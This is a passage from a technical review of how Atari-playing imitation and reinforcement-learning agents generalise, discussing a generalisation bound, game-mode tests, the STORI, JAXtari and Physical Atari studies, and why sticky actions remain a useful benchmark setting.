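More than doubling the ordinary recordings barely helped, so the extra steps in the recordings of blindfolded players can't explain why those recordings worked better. A player who sees the whole maze takes the shortest route, and a clone can imitate that by memorising which route belongs to which maze. A blindfolded player has to search for the cheese, and a clone that learns how to search can use the same method in any maze.

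Zisselman and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far a clone falls short of the best player. One part of it is proportional to

√(I / m),

where m is the number of different levels in the recordings and I measures how much the demonstrator's play relies on information about the particular level. Quadrupling the number of levels halves this part, and so does cutting I to a quarter. A different part shrinks with the number of recordings per level.

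If every level of an Atari game is the same in every recording, m is effectively 1. More recordings would help the clone copy the demonstrator in that game, but they would not shrink the √(I / m) term. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that such a clone will fail elsewhere, and Zisselman and colleagues did not test Atari. It does suggest that experimenters who want an imitator to handle new levels should collect demonstrations from more levels before collecting more from the same one.

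### Game modes as a test of imitation

Researchers could test imitators on new levels in Atari itself by using the game modes added in 2018. For example, they could train an imitator on recordings from one mode of Freeway and test it in the others. None of the imitation scores in the earlier sections comes from a test like this.

An imitator might score low in the new mode only because the mode is harder. To check this, the experimenter could train a second imitator on recordings from the new mode. If the second did well there and the first did not, difficulty alone could not explain the first imitator's failure. The experimenter could also use modes to test a reward model without training another agent, by recording games of varying quality in the new mode and checking whether the predicted totals still followed the hidden scores.

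Some game modes would make poor tests because they need a different strategy from the one in the recordings. In Space Invaders, for example, a recording with visible invaders doesn't show how to play when the invaders are invisible.

### STORI and JAXtari

Two newer tools allow changes that the original cartridges did not. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, modified Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist to add several kinds of uncertainty. Their taxonomy has five types:

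- Random actions sometimes replace the agent's own.
- Random events happen whatever the agent does. In Breakout, for example, a brick may survive a hit.
- The rules change partway through an episode.
- The agent has to work out the state of the game from the picture, as it does in ordinary Atari.
- Part of the necessary information is missing from the picture.

Researchers trained two reinforcement-learning agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, which both learn to predict how the game will unfold. STORM averaged 24.2 points in ordinary Breakout. It averaged 16.4 when a quarter of hits failed to break the brick, 12.1 when the ball was visible in only part of the gap between bricks and paddle, and 9.2 when random actions replaced 30% of its choices.

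Barsainyan and colleagues argue that an agent that can handle sticky actions may not be able to handle other kinds of randomness. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They trained a new agent for each kind of uncertainty instead of testing a trained agent on a different kind, and they modelled unreliable actions by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, not by repeating its previous action as sticky actions do.

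In any test of this sort, an agent can score well by finding a way around the added uncertainty. They found an example in Bank Heist, where the player robs banks in a series of mazes. When they hid the city blocks in 75% of frames, DreamerV3 still averaged 850 points, compared with 43 for STORM. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates and rob nearby banks, then leave for the next city, so it mostly avoided the hidden streets.

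In *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games as ordinary program code that researchers can edit. An earlier tool, HackAtari, changed games through the console's memory and could not move the ladders in Kangaroo, because the game does not store their positions there. JAXtari lets researchers move them, replace the pictures of objects, change what earns points or remove enemies. Its main test set of 15 games includes Montezuma's Revenge, for which the ALE has only one mode.

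Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the unmodified versions of those 15 games and tested them on modified ones. They measured the change in performance as

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|,

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. If an agent scores 1,100 in the original and 350 in the modified game, and random play scores 100 in both, PC is (250 − 1,000) / 1,000 = −0.75. The agent has lost three-quarters of its advantage over random play.

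PC was negative for most of the modifications, including some that made the game easier. On several games, swapping the pictures of objects was enough to break agents that played from the screen. These agents had learned by trial and error, so agents can come to depend on details of one version of a game even without demonstrations.

These experiments didn't use sticky actions, so they don't show whether agents trained with sticky actions would have coped better. JAXtari also only approximates the original games, and its scores are not interchangeable with the ALE's.

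### Physical Atari

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) left the games unchanged, but their agent watches a small screen through a camera and plays using a robot that moves a real joystick. The game keeps running while the agent responds, which takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, plus the time the neural network needs to choose an action. The 165-millisecond delay is far longer than the usual delay from sticky actions, but it is fairly steady, so an agent can learn to allow for it.

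Javed and colleagues trained agents on six games for six hours each, then moved them to a second robot built to the same design, where all six did worse. In Pong, the agent still moved the paddle towards the ball but kept missing it by a small margin. It was clearly responding to the screen, but a tiny difference in timing made it lose points. A large drop in score under sticky actions can likewise come from an agent that reacts to what it sees but has learned one exact delay.

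In two games, Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its performance improved. They leave a comparison with agents trained on human data to future work. The papers on STORI and JAXtari also report only reinforcement learning from the game's own rewards, with no demonstrations or learned reward functions. All the imitation experiments with new layouts in this group of studies took place outside Atari.

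### Why keep Atari with sticky actions?

One reason to test on the ALE rather than a new benchmark is that it has more than a decade of published scores. Researchers can compare a new imitation method with DQfD or Go-Explore on the same games, provided the papers report the same settings. On a new benchmark, they have to run the older methods again, as Gulcehre and colleagues did with DQfD, and the comparison depends on how well they reproduce those methods.

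Testing a finished agent with sticky actions also takes little work, because it needs only one changed setting and no new recordings, levels or training. In Delfosse and colleagues' measurements, the fastest version of the ALE ran up to 360,000 steps a second on a large server. At that speed, the emulator would run a thousand 12-minute games in about 30 seconds, though running the agent's network would add time. To test an imitator on new layouts, someone has to design them and probably record demonstrations in several.

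Results from sticky actions are also easier to interpret. If the same agent scores much lower with sticky actions turned on, the unreliable timing caused the drop, and the experimenter can use scores from a person or an agent trained with the noise to judge how much of it was avoidable. But changing the game's content can alter its difficulty, goal and best strategy at once. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some of their modifications do this and make comparisons ambiguous.

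If the key is in the same place in every demonstration, the demonstrations fit two rules equally well, "fetch the key" and "go to that spot". An imitator that goes to the old spot after the key has moved is still consistent with the demonstrations. It is more reasonable to expect an imitator to recover from a jump that starts two frames late, because the goal and the route are unchanged.
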